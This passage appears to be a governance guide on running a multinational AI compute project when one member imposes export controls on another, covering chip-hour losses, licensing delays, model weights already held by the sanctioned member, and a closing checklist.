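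A may decide that the site itself is a risk because C's nationals work there, and stop all new chip exports to B. The United States took a similar step in November 2026, when it added licence requirements for five countries. If A stops exports to B, the dispute affects every member.

Suppose B expects 30,000 new chips on 1 May. Licences for American chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The project would lose 54.7 million chip-hours if the licence took 76 days, 21.6 million if it took 30 days, and 129.6 million if it took 180 days.

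A has a 40 per cent share, so it would lose the most. After 76 days, A would have lost 21.9 million chip-hours and D 5.5 million. The mediator should show A's delegation these figures early, because the officials who wrote the order may not know that their own researchers are losing chip-hours because of it.

B should first ask A which technology it is worried about, which the charter obliges A to state within 10 days. B could then keep the new chips in a separate area and move C's nationals to work that involves no controlled technology. Dismissing everyone from C would satisfy A quickly, but it would go further than A's law requires and might break B's employment law. A list of staff sorted by passport, with no column for what each person can access, is a sign that B is heading towards such dismissals.

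Meanwhile, B can apply for deemed-export licences for the few people it cannot replace. It should not expect them soon, since 35 per cent of the companies that answered Zheng's question about such problems complained of delays in getting these licences.

A's exemption covers spare parts for the site, so replacement chips for the existing cluster should still arrive. A faster replacement might not if A's office classifies it as a new chip.

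### If C already has the weights

Suppose instead that the members received their copies of the first model in January, before A acted. C can run its copy on its own chips whatever A orders. C still loses 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, but its payments should fall by less because it has already received part of what it paid for.

On the first day, B should record which version C holds, when it arrived and which conditions the members marked on it. A's engineers must stop helping C install or adapt the model unless they have a licence. Demanding the copy back would only use up time in mediation.

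The mediator could seek written confirmation from C that the marked conditions still apply, including to models derived from the copy. C might also agree to report any theft of the weights. In exchange, A could offer supervised use of the next model and a date for reviewing the sanctions. C has less reason to accept than in the main example, because it can work without the project for perhaps a year before its model is out of date.

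Cutting C off from safety information would be particularly harmful here. If D's researchers found a way to make the model ignore its safeguards, C's copy would have the same weakness, and the members' own security would depend partly on C repairing it. A's exemption covers such warnings, so if C were missing from the distribution list, someone would have treated its suspension as an expulsion. A repair that contained new weights or controlled code might still need a licence, for which the charter gives A's office 10 days.

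### Checklist

- Read the order itself, and write the relevant provision beside every flow you stop.
- Save C's logs, data and running jobs before closing any account.
- Pause C alone, and keep any full stop to a few hours.
- Apply for licences the same day, with a narrower request in case A refuses the first.
- Set the access system to close C's accounts when a licence expires.
- Hold C's payments where neither side can spend them, and treat C as paid up.
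- Check that no other member is running C's work under its own name.
- Give the suspension a review date, and write down the terms of C's return.
- Keep sending C safety information.
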